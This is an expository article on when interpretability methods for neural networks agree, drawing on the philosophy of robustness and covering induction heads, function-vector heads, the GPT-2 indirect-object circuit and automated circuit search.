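# Where interpretability methods have agreed and disagreed: the record

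## What it means for two interpretability methods to agree

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, not a person, so a finished network comes with no description of how it works.

Most of the networks researchers now study this way are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier positions to later ones. GPT-2 small, a language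 model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers have often studied since, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

Researchers have several methods for studying the parts of a network, but usually no known correct answers to check the results against. If two methods with different assumptions give the same answer about the same network, that cross-method agreement is often the best available sign that the answer concerns the network and is not a by-product of the method. Running one method on twenty networks can show that a result recurs, but an error built into the method would recur too.

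### The argument from coincidence

The philosopher Ian Hacking explained why agreement of this kind should persuade anyone in a 1981 paper, *Do We See Through a Microscope?*, and again in a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. *Do We See Through a Microscope?* starts with a problem from his first laboratory work. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets show small dots called dense bodies, which could be structures in the platelet or artefacts of the microscope. To test this, slices of platelet were fixed to a tiny metal grid with a capital letter in each square, and electron micrographs were taken. Specimens with striking arrangements of dots were then viewed under a fluorescence microscope. The letters ensured that an observer was comparing the same part of the same cell, and in square P, for example, the dots had the same arrangement in both pictures.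 Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he changed his mind after five minutes with the finished micrographs.

One instrument relies on electrons passing through the specimen and the other on light that a dye re-emits. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two processes with so little in common kept producing the same false pattern. He did not claim that the agreement showed what dense bodies are or whether they do anything, which are questions for biochemistry. He also did not think the argument was conclusive or the only reason for belief. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell and watches it arrive has another reason.

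The argument works only if the two processes are independent, and the best-known objection to it concerns a case where scientists thought they were. Nicolas Rasmussen published the objection in 1993, and *Defending Robustness* (Culp, 1994) describes it. For 15 years, electron microscopists read micrographs of specimens prepared by a variety of techniques as evidence for the mesosome, a bag-shaped membrane structure in bacteria. They then concluded that the preparation techniques had created the structure. Rasmussen argued from this case that agreement across techniques fails as a test of what is real.

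Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, reply that the mesosome case never met the condition of independence. They call it "pseudorobustness", in which lines of evidence look varied but share a possible source of error. Biologists had reported mesosomes under both light and electron microscopes, but changing the microscope does not remove an artefact introduced during specimen preparation. The reply saves the argument but makes it harder to apply, because biologists in the 1960s had also varied their fixation techniques, and only later did it become clear that this was the wrong sort of variation. Anyone who claims independence therefore has to argue for it case by case.

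Stegenga and Menon also give the condition a precise form. Let H be a hypothesis and E1 and E2 two results that favour it. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If neither result carries information about the other once the truth or falsity of H is settled, the ratios multiply:

LR(E1 and E2) = LR(E1) × LR(E2)

Suppose the odds that an attention head matters to some behaviour are 1 to 4, and a method is four times as likely to flag a head that matters as one that doesn't. One positive result makes the odds even. A positive result from a second, independent method with the same ratio raises them to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. If the second method errs on exactly the same heads as the first, the odds stay even.

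Two methods can use different apparatus and still lack this kind of independence. Stegenga and Menon show that two lines of evidence that rest on different materials and theories can together support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone. They do not require that two methods share no assumptions, which probably never happens. Shared assumptions cause trouble when they are themselves in dispute. Two microscopes can both rely on wave optics, for example, because nobody seriously doubts it.

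### The methods and the questions they answer

Weight reading is the most direct method. The researcher multiplies out a network's weight matrices to work out what a component would do to any input, without running the network on data. The result describes what the component can compute, but not how often the relevant inputs occur. Large networks also have too many paths through their weights for a person to read.

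A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is true. For an activation h, it computes a vector of class scores, Wh + b, and picks the class with the highest score. High accuracy on new examples means that a weighted sum can extract the information from h, but it does not show that the rest of the network uses that information.

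A sparse autoencoder (SAE) dispenses with labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

For any one input, nearly all the z's are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is an SAE latent. It is inactive on most inputs, and people try to name it from the texts on which it is active. Researchers use SAEs to find recurring patterns that account for the activations a few at a time, whether or not anyone has labeled those patterns.

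The remaining methods change the computation while it runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see whether the behaviour survives. Activation patching uses two runs, for instance one on a sentence about Paris and one on the same sentence with Rome in its place. The researcher copies a single activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the output shifts towards that of the first run. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or fixes a latent at a chosen value, to change what the model writes. Much of this work tries to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour it reproduces when they ablate everything else.

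### How two methods can differ and both be right

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these questions with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation goes along with refusing a request. Probes and SAEs give evidence of this kind. The next rung covers interventions, such as whether changing the activation changes the refusal rate. Ablation, patching and steering give evidence of this kind. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. For example, an activation may predict refusal perfectly because an earlier layer encodes another concept that causes both. In that case, the probe is accurate but steering along its direction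 does nothing, even though both experiments were done correctly.

In a toy network, for example, three units, A, B and C, each hold a copy of the input x, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if A or B holds a 1, and C has no connection to the output.

| Unit | Accuracy of a probe for x | Effect of setting the unit to zero when x = 1 | Effect of patching in its value from an x = 1 run when x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
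| A | 100% | None: B still holds a 1 | Output changes from 0 to 1 |
| B | 100% | None: A still holds a 1 | Output changes from 0 to 1 |
| C | 100% | None | None |

All three units matter equally when judged by the probe, none matters when judged by ablation, and only A and B matter when judged by patching. Every entry in the table is correct. Ablating one unit tests whether the network can do without it, while patching tests whether the unit alone is enough to move the output, so the two methods give different results when a unit has a backup copy. Reading the weights would explain the whole pattern, as would ablating A and B together, which does change the output. But in a real network, nobody knows beforehand which units back each other up.

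Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list what each method needs before its result supports a causal claim, which helps trace a disagreement to its source. Patching results depend, among other things, on the patch not activating a parallel pathway that was inactive in the original run. Claims built on SAEs are valid only if the dictionary has recovered the network's own features rather than one of many equally good decompositions of the same activations. When a researcher ablates the direction a probe has found, interpreting the result requires that direction to contain everything the network represents about the concept. If it contains only half, the behaviour may survive and the concept will wrongly look irrelevant.

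Several interpretability methods share assumptions, which makes the mesosome case a worrying precedent. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes each concept as a direction and adds the directions up. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, observe that much interpretability work assumes this, often informally or implicitly. Linear probes, SAEs and steering vectors all rely on it, so all three could fail together if the network stores some concept in another way.

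Zhang and McCoy's experiments show how closely the methods are related. They fitted networks' activations with a tensor product representation, a formula that pairs each item with its position and sums the pairs. For inputs, they chose sequences of six numbers and sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", whose content they already knew. They built probes, SAEs and patching interventions from the fitted formula, and these performed comparably to the ordinary versions. The formula accounted for over 90% of the variance in models that produce sentence embeddings. For large language models, they report only that it accounted for over 60%.

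This agreement may mean that the methods are detecting a single real structure, which is how Zhang and McCoy interpret it. It may also mean that the methods are so similar that they were likely to match anyway. Both readings are probably right to some degree. When a probe and an SAE latent point the same way, that is decent evidence about *which* direction carries a concept, but poor evidence that a direction is the right way to describe the concept.

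### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers use the word "agree" for several relations between results, and these come apart.

Two methods agree on the component when they identify the same attention heads, neurons or layers. The standard example is induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in a text. The natural way to measure this agreement is the overlap between the lists of components that the two methods produce.

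Agreement on the direction is more specific than agreement on the layer. A layer's activation space contains many directions, so two researchers can both point to layer 15 and have found different things in it. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine between their two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two methods agree on the algorithm if they support the same account of the steps the network takes from input to output. This kind of agreement is the hardest to score, because two accounts may match in outline but conflict in detail. Finding the same components is not enough to show that two methods agree on the algorithm, since the same components can be compatible with more than one algorithm.

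Two methods agree on usefulness if they do a task, such as flagging harmful requests, about equally well, or if success on one test goes with success on another. The conflict between SAEs and linear probes since 2024 is largely about usefulness. Joshi and colleagues describe a wider shift towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results and puts less weight on whether they explain the model. A method can describe something real in the network and still do worse at a task than another method. A method can also do well by exploiting a correlation that disappears on kinds of data absent from training, so out-of-distribution tests, which use such data, carry extra weight.

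### How much agreement chance produces

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If two methods each name 10 of them at random, the expected number in common is 10 × 10 / 144, or 0.69. They will share none about 48% of the time, and three or more only about 2% of the time. A common score for agreement is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 10 that share 7 heads score 7/13, or 0.54. Random choice would produce 7 or more shared heads about once in 16 million tries, so a score of 0.54 is far above chance here, even though it may look middling.

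The Jaccard figure means little without the lengths of the lists. If two methods each pick 72 of a model's 144 heads at random, they will share 36 on average, which gives an overlap of 36/108, or 0.33. Uniform random choice is also too easy to beat as a baseline. If both methods tend to favour the last four layers for an uninteresting reason, such as the size of the activations there, they are in effect choosing from 48 heads, and two lists of ten will share about 2.1 heads by chance. A fair baseline draws random heads that resemble the chosen ones in layer and activation size.

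The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.017, so a cosine of 0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. But real activations do not spread evenly over the space, and their cosines vary as if there were far fewer dimensions. If zero-centred vectors have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along their main axes, the effective number of dimensions is roughly (Σλ)² / Σλ². If this is 100, the standard deviation is 0.10, and a cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from zero. Activations may also share a common offset, which raises their cosines. Two vectors that each have half their squared length along the same direction, and are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.5.

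Searching for a match raises the similarity expected by chance again. Even in an evenly filled space, the best match among 16,384 random directions will have a cosine near 0.07, about four standard deviations from zero. Bas van Fraassen, the philosopher Hacking was arguing against, made a related point in 1985 when he noted that microscopists may calibrate one instrument against another, in which case they have made the pictures match. The philosopher William Seager called van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", and that seems fair for the platelets, since Skaer was expecting a mismatch. The worry is harder to dismiss in interpretability. A researcher who searches thousands of latents and keeps the one closest to a probe's direction has selected for agreement, and needs a fresh test to learn anything from it.

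Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations. Scores for the same trait by two methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits by two methods. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits by one method, because otherwise the method affects the scores more than the trait does.

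Suppose a probe for truthfulness has a cosine of 0.45 with an SAE latent that people have labelled "true statements", far above the standard deviation of 0.017 for random vectors. Now suppose the same probe has a cosine of 0.40 with a latent for positive sentiment. Most of the apparent agreement then has nothing to do with truth. It might come from a common offset, or from training examples in which the true sentences were also the cheerful ones. Comparing the probe with latents for unrelated concepts takes little extra work, since the vectors are already available, and it catches problems that no formula for random vectors can detect.

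### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), an early case of applying several methods to a single unit, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Each neuron seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. They generated images to excite a neuron as strongly as possible, and these filled with curves. They sorted photographs by how strongly the neuron responded and labelled them by hand. They also measured its response to artificial curves of different radius and orientation. Finally, they rotated images and found that as one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation started, which is very nearly Campbell and Fiske's comparison. These tests are not fully independent, because each measures responses to pictures. The drawn curves do remove one shared weakness, because they lack the textures that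 happen to accompany curves in photographs. The evidence least like the rest came from a 2021 follow-up, *Curve Circuits*, in which the group read the weights that build the detectors out of simpler line detectors and then wrote a working set of curve detectors by hand.

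## Induction heads: one attention pattern found by several methods, from 2021

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the curve-detector papers, later moved to Anthropic, where he discovered induction heads in small language models. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token when A appears again. For example, the surname "Dursley" can split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in a text, an induction head can complete a later "Durs" with "ley". The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it also works on names that never occurred in training.

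### How two heads continue a pattern

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the mechanism in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* from the weights of transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers, which process each position separately in an ordinary transformer. The mechanism needs one head in each layer. In the sequence A B … A, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from B to the A before it and writes the signal "preceded by A" into B's residual stream. At the second A, the induction head in the second layer compares the current token with these signals at all earlier positions. The signal at B matches, so the head attends to B, copies it to the current position and raises its logit, the network's score for B as the next token.

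Two matrices, each a product of a head's weights, describe these steps. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where a head attends. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what it writes once it attends there. Let a and b be the vectors for tokens A and B, and let P be the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. After the first layer, leaving out everything else in the residual stream, B's position holds b + Pa. The induction head's attention score from the second A to B is then

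aᵀW_QK(b + Pa) = aᵀW_QK b + aᵀW_QK P a

The last term does the matching, and it is large for any A if the product W_QK P pairs each token with itself. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If B scores 6 and 99 other earlier tokens each score 0, B gets 80% of the attention. The head then adds roughly W_OV b to the residual stream at the second A, which raises B's logit if W_OV acts as a copying matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys, the vectors that the second head compares with the current token.

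They tested this account on the weights by looking at eigenvalues. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and here each diagonal entry measures how strongly a token matches itself or raises its own logit. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest matching in the query-key term and copying in the output-value term. All the induction heads were strongly positive on both. They had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the test was circular. But they had selected for the size of the connection, which does not determine the sign of its eigenvalues. They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words go together doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

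One of their diagrams originally omitted some of the connections between heads because of a bug in their software. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Chan and colleagues used another two-layer attention-only model to measure how much the simple account leaves out. Causal scrubbing replaces every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is complete, this should not make the predictions worse. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens where induction tends to help. Keeping only the inputs that the simple account treats as relevant recovered just 35% of that gap.

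The parts of the simple account scored higher when tested separately. The claim that the head copies only the token's own embedding recovered 90%, and the claim that its keys come only from the previous-token head recovered 79%. The weakest part, at 51%, was the claim that the head's query depends only on the current token. Chan and colleagues reached 86% by letting the match extend over the last three tokens and by including first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. They had asked some of the Anthropic researchers who proposed the simple account to guess its score beforehand, and the guesses were roughly right, so those researchers evidently knew it was a simplification.

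### Random tokens, training curves and ablation

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, extended the work to 34 transformers, some with billions of weights. Reading weights is much harder once a model has MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. Researchers now often compute an induction score, the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a version with 1,000 tokens repeated once.

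Heads that fit the behavioural definition of an induction head can use different algorithms. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 work with positions. An earlier head finds where the current token last occurred and copies that position, and the induction head shifts the position forward by one.

The larger study tested a much bolder idea, that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means predicting better by using the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They did not expect literal copying to account for all of it, and proposed that heads of the same type also do a fuzzy version, predicting B after A when something similar to A was earlier followed by something similar to B.

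Part of their evidence was the timing of changes during training. In every model with more than one layer, the loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which cannot have ordinary induction heads, showed neither the bump nor much in-context learning.

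Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture to see whether the jump would move. For each head they mixed the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The network learns the value of s, between 0 and 1. This smeared key does the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and deeper models with them developed it earlier than usual. The group raised the worry that the timing evidence might instead reflect a point in training where layers learn to work together in general, which produces induction heads and other mechanisms at once. This cannot explain the one-layer result, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine, but smeared keys may help with things other than induction.

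The researchers also ran ablations on small models, and removing induction heads from the attention-only ones eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models, but looked there for heads that passed the random-token test and also did something more abstract. In a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), one such head attended from a word in a translated sentence to the original word whose translation should come next. Another sorted lines such as "July bird" and "blue pear" into four categories, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. These cases make fuzzy induction plausible, but there are only a few, and the researchers chose them. The translation head scored 0.85 for matching but only 0.20 for copying, compared with a copying score of 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

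Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
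| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The bottom-right entry seems to overstate the evidence. The researchers had saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model during training, so two changes could seem simultaneous even if they were not very close together. They also accepted that larger models have room for other mechanisms, which might appear in the same window and account for more of the improvement than induction does.

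### Finding the heads again

Later methods found induction heads again, but not all of these rediscoveries were independent. Automated circuit search systematically applies activation patching to a network's connections and keeps the ones that matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) judged its search by how well it recovered circuits that people had already mapped by hand. Because the known heads were used to test the search, a match served more as evidence that the search worked than as new evidence for the heads.

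Sparse autoencoders came closer to an independent discovery. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the combined outputs of the heads in each attention layer, without any reference to induction. They found hundreds of latents that each signal a particular next token by induction. One, in a two-layer model, becomes active when "board" followed the current token earlier in the text, as in "blackboard … black". To check this label, they compared the latent with a simple rule that identifies such cases. The latent's stronger activations closely followed the rule. In a million tokens, 68 cases fitted the rule without activating the latent, often because the text gave even better grounds for predicting a different token. The researchers already knew about induction and had written heuristics to detect it, so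 their naming of the latents was not independent.

Kissane and colleagues also used the SAE to learn more about two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 5.1 and 5.5, that earlier work had already identified as induction heads. The latents most associated with head 5.1 were mainly active when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text. To confirm this without the SAE, they measured attention on random repeated tokens. Head 5.1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the match was two tokens or longer, while 5.5 already scored 0.7 with a one-token match. They then took real passages with a longer match and replaced a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still scored 0.43.

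The corrected diagram from Elhage and colleagues and the scrubbing experiments had also suggested that induction heads match over several tokens, so three methods led to the same refinement, although each was applied to a different model. However, an earlier study of a two-layer model had found longer matches in both of the model's induction heads, whereas in GPT-2 small one of the two heads specialises in them.

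The SAEs also suggest that an induction head may do more than one job. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten latents most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found that all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. Ablating an induction head may therefore remove other functions besides induction.

### How much in-context learning do they explain?

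Activation patching produced the main rival to the larger claim. In 2023 and 2024, two groups, led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd, reported that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task in a prompt, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations can make a model produce antonyms, for example, even when the prompt contains no examples of them.

To find the heads responsible, Todd's group gave a model prompts with several input-output pairs, such as words and their antonyms, and averaged each head's output over the prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task, and patched in one head's average output:

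function-vector score = P(correct answer with the patch) − P(correct answer without it)

A head scores high if its average output restores some of the correct behaviour. The induction score instead measures where a head attends when given random tokens, without any intervention.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) computed both scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

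Function-vector heads and induction heads may still be related. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, and two random sets of 20 would have none in common about two times in three. In Pythia 70M, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head. The full ranking is more informative. In most of the models, function-vector heads were around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

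This correlation matters for ablation, because removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated each set without correcting for this overlap. Few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten examples in the prompt, fell more when they removed function-vector heads, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones. Earlier studies had found such damage and taken it as support for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt then ablated induction heads again but kept the top function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, the damage was about the same as from random ablation. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still clearly reduced accuracy. In the smallest model the two kinds of heads had similar effects, and the gap widened with model size.

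The result reversed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, as Olsson and colleagues had. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads then did more damage than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap shrank with model size. In the smallest models, neither ablation did much more damage than a random one. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had described in-context learning both in terms of loss and as performance on few-shot tasks. They chose loss as the more general meaning and assumed that it would, on average, go along with few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations suggest that different heads support the two.

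Measuring few-shot accuracy also probably favored function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for finding the heads and for testing the ablations, so they did not simply select heads that suited the test tasks. But the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures attention on random text. The correct answer was also absent from the prompt, so literal copying could not supply it. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that literal induction helps in ordinary text. It is stronger evidence against the fuzzy version, which Olsson and colleagues had offered as an explanation of abstract tasks.

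Induction heads look more important in the training history than in the ablations. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving throughout training. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training that later fell, while Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads. They suggest that induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. To test this, they propose removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form, since ablating a trained model cannot show what it needed in order to learn.

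Later work has made the two mechanisms harder to distinguish. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had to infer from examples that every sum in the prompt is one too high. Using path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, the researchers found a structure much like the induction circuit. Where an ordinary induction head would write a token, the last heads in this structure each wrote a different part of the function "add one". The same arrangement might therefore support both copying and some function vectors. Learning that appears to happen in induction heads can also depend on other heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating heads that matched the current context to earlier ones made the induction heads worse at learning where to attend, and hurt prediction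 much more than ablating random heads did.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected function-vector heads in three Pythia models by how sensitive they were to the answers in the examples. Some of these heads pushed towards the correct answer and others pushed against it. Ablating both kinds together can make the group look less important than its members are. Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by how much they raised the probability of the correct answer, which should mostly have selected the heads that push towards it.

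The most recent comparison is *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), from October. It covers three models, of which one is standard, one gained layers during training, and one runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads, as Yin and Steinhardt would predict. The researchers also tracked the loss across 4,096-token contexts with 9% of heads ablated. Early in the text, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, but that damage then levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing and eventually became larger in the grown and looped models.

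How much in-context learning induction heads explain depends on the measure, the model and the position in the text, so a single percentage would mean little without all three. Weight reading, random-token tests, ablation and SAEs support the narrower claim that some heads match the current text to an earlier passage and copy what came next. Yin and Steinhardt do not dispute that claim, and they rely on it in their induction score.

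## The indirect-object circuit: hand analysis against automated search, from 2022

Induction heads also appear, with a different function, in the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, while John, whose name appears twice, is the subject.

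Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the circuit in GPT-2 small. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the correct name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

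A simple rule solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out something close to this rule.

### Working back from the answer

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it mixes the head's direct effect on one component with effects that pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. They ran the model on a task sentence and on a matching sentence that used three unrelated names with no repeats. Then, on the task sentence, they replaced only what one head passes directly to a chosen target, using that head's output from the three-name sentence, and checked whether the logit difference fell, which would show that the connection mattered.

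Their first target was the output. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) caused a large drop, so they asked which earlier heads affect where these three attend. That led to four heads in layers 7 and 8, and the same question about those four led further back. In the order in which information flows, the classes are:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
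| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | 7 in all | The second "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Pass this signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
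| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Take over when the name movers are missing |

Patching, attention patterns and weights agree about what the three name movers do. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the vectors for names by each head's output-value matrix, to see what the head would write if it attended to a name perfectly. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

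Two of the induction heads passed the usual test on repeated random tokens, but in this circuit they signal a name's position instead of copying the next token. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from the duplicate-token and induction heads that gave the wrong position for the first "John", the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large. A head can thus meet the standard definition of an induction head and still perform a function outside that definition. Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads produce the position signal.

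### Faithfulness and the backup heads

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness figure of 87%. They left the MLP layers intact. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first leaves the model unable to do the task, so the circuit's 26 heads are not sufficient by themselves.

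Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to copy the name. They called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". Four of these behave much like name movers even before the ablation, and the other four behave in various ways, such as attending equally to both names. The team guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

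Someone using only ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, but path patching ranks them first. Both results are correct, as they were for the units with backup copies in the toy network.

Backup heads also make faithfulness a poor guide to whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that had no backup or negative heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference came within about 0.1 of the full model's, closer than their own circuit's. But it stopped matching the model when they removed the same heads from both, because only the model had backup heads. Their own circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. It failed when they searched for the most damaging sets, with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

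### What automated search recovered

Tracing the circuit took a great deal of manual work. ACDC, the automated search from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treats the model as a graph of connections between heads, MLP layers, inputs and outputs, with 32,923 connections in the detailed version for GPT-2 small. It starts at the output and works backwards, trying to remove each connection by replacing what it carries with the value from a three-name sentence. Let G be the full model, H the graph so far, and H′ the same graph with one more connection removed. The connection goes for good if

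KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the graph's predictions are from the full model's. A lower threshold τ keeps more connections.

With the threshold τ set to 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the hand-traced circuit. Nine heads picked at random would all be in that circuit about once in 18 million tries. But ACDC missed the other 17 heads, so the Jaccard overlap is 9/26, or 0.35. The claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for this task is therefore wrong.

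The nine heads include name movers and S-inhibition heads but neither negative name mover. Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves about whether any previous-token heads are among the nine. When they lowered τ to 0.00398, ACDC found both negative name movers, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Those extra heads might be mistakes by ACDC or omissions from the hand analysis, and comparing the two lists cannot show which.

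To score ACDC as a whole, Conmy and colleagues labeled every connection as in or out of the hand-traced circuit. At each threshold they computed the share of the circuit's connections ACDC found and the share of other connections it wrongly kept. Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect match and roughly 0.5 for guessing. They tested two older pruning methods the same way. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks them by gradients.

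| What the search tries to preserve | Replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions (KL) | From a three-name sentence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | From a three-name sentence | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| All predictions (KL) | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

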